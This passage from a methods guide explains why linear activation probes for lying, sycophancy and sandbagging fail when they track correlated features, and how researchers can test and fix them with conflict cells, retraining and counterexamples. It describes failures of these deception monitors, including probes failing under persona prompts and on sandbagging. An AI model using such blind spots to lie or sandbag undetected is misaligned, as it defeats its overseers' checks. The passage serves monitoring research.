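A researcher can begin by listing every feature that might separate the positive and negative training texts. Obvious candidates are the system prompt, topic, language, length, format and source. Likelihood can also differ, though a reader can't see it. In von Klinski and colleagues' original persona data, for instance, the true answer was also the more probable one in 83% of pairs. A language model's descriptions of the principal components may suggest more features. The list can help a researcher find correlations, but it can't show which of them affect the probe, and it will never be complete.

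The list should include features that vary only in deployment. The first probe in von Klinski and colleagues' table was trained on bare statements, which contain no instructions to obey, yet it scored 0.070 on compliance. Compliance could not have correlated with truth in that training data, so one possible cause is that the directions for truth and compliance overlap.

The next step is to measure how far each feature moves the activations. This requires texts with each of the four combinations of the two features, processed with the same layer, pooling and preprocessing that the probe uses. A feature's vector is estimated as half the average difference between activations on texts with and without it, with the other feature balanced across the two groups. For short vectors, the inner product of estimates from two halves of the data gives a less biased squared length than squaring the length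 of a single estimate. If the noise is roughly equal in every direction and the features are perfectly correlated, the probe should track the feature with the longer vector. This prediction can fail when several correlated features act together, or when generated texts differ in unintended ways.

Von Klinski and colleagues have released their questions and responses, so anyone with the models could measure truth, persona and the fit between them in all four cells. Without such measurements, most of the failures above remain untested against the length rule:

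| Failure | Suspected companion | Relation to the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| Truth reverses on negated statements | Close association | Fits: the reversal and its change across layers are as expected, though direct lengths by layer would be better evidence |
| False but compliant answers rank higher | Compliance | Untested, and the result varies between models |
| Probes fail under a shared persona prompt | Fit between answer and prompt | Untested, and requires an interaction term |
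| Role-play probes fail on sandbagging | Unknown | Untested |
| Probes fail without textual evidence | Words about the behaviour | Untested, though a long companion vector would have this effect |
| Proficiency probes fail on new collections | Language and topic | Untested, and different rating methods may contribute |

Scoring the probe on both conflict cells then shows how it behaves. It helps to report the average scores as well as the AUROC, and to train a second probe on balanced data to see what accuracy is possible. If the second probe succeeds where the first fails, the information was available and the first probe used the wrong direction. The test can't identify the companion uniquely, because anything else that changes between the cells would have the same effect. Passing several tests also doesn't rule out further companions. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least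 0.990 on all three special tests but only 0.171 under a shared persona prompt.

Retraining with different penalties and preprocessing can help explain a failure. If a weaker penalty or whitening moves the probe towards the intended feature, the training data probably contain exceptions, or the companion lies along a noisy direction. If neither changes the result, a perfect correlation with roughly equal noise is more likely. Token position is also worth varying, because using the end-of-turn token improved the persona results so much. None of these changes can add evidence that the training labels lack. A researcher who uses conflict cells to choose the settings needs separate conflict cells for the final test. Otherwise the score will be too optimistic, for the same reason that Yoo and Skapars' upper bound is.

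The remaining step is to add training examples that break the correlation. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* uses a simple version of this for sycophancy. In 29% of its negative examples, the model agrees with a user who is right, so agreement alone doesn't determine the label. Another way is to pair a positive and a negative reply to the same prompt. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) builds three of its four test sets for harmful replies this way, so a probe that detects only the topic scores at chance on those three.

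Checkervarty also measured how much generated data a probe needs. For each of three concepts, he trained probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations and estimated the number that gave half of the eventual improvement:

| Concept | Examples for half the gain, typical test set | Examples for half the gain, training on one kind of conversation | AUROC on other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 22 | 7 | 0.98 |
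| Harmful reply | 22 | 7 | 0.86 |
| Following an instruction | 164 | 11 | 0.80 |

(In the middle column, the test conversations are of the same kind as the training ones.) Probes learned each kind of conversation about equally fast, but for instruction-following, examples of one kind helped less with the others. The same may be true of counterexamples. If so, a few dozen lies without the feature that usually accompanies them, spread over many situations, could help more than hundreds from one situation. However, these experiments didn't test a weak feature correlated with a strong one, and the earlier counterexample results suggest that features as weak as lying may need far more examples.

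If adding the examples makes the scores on new conflict cells follow the intended feature more closely, the correlation was at least part of the problem. But the new examples can introduce other correlations, and once one correlated feature is no longer useful, the probe may track another, so the measurements need repeating after each addition.
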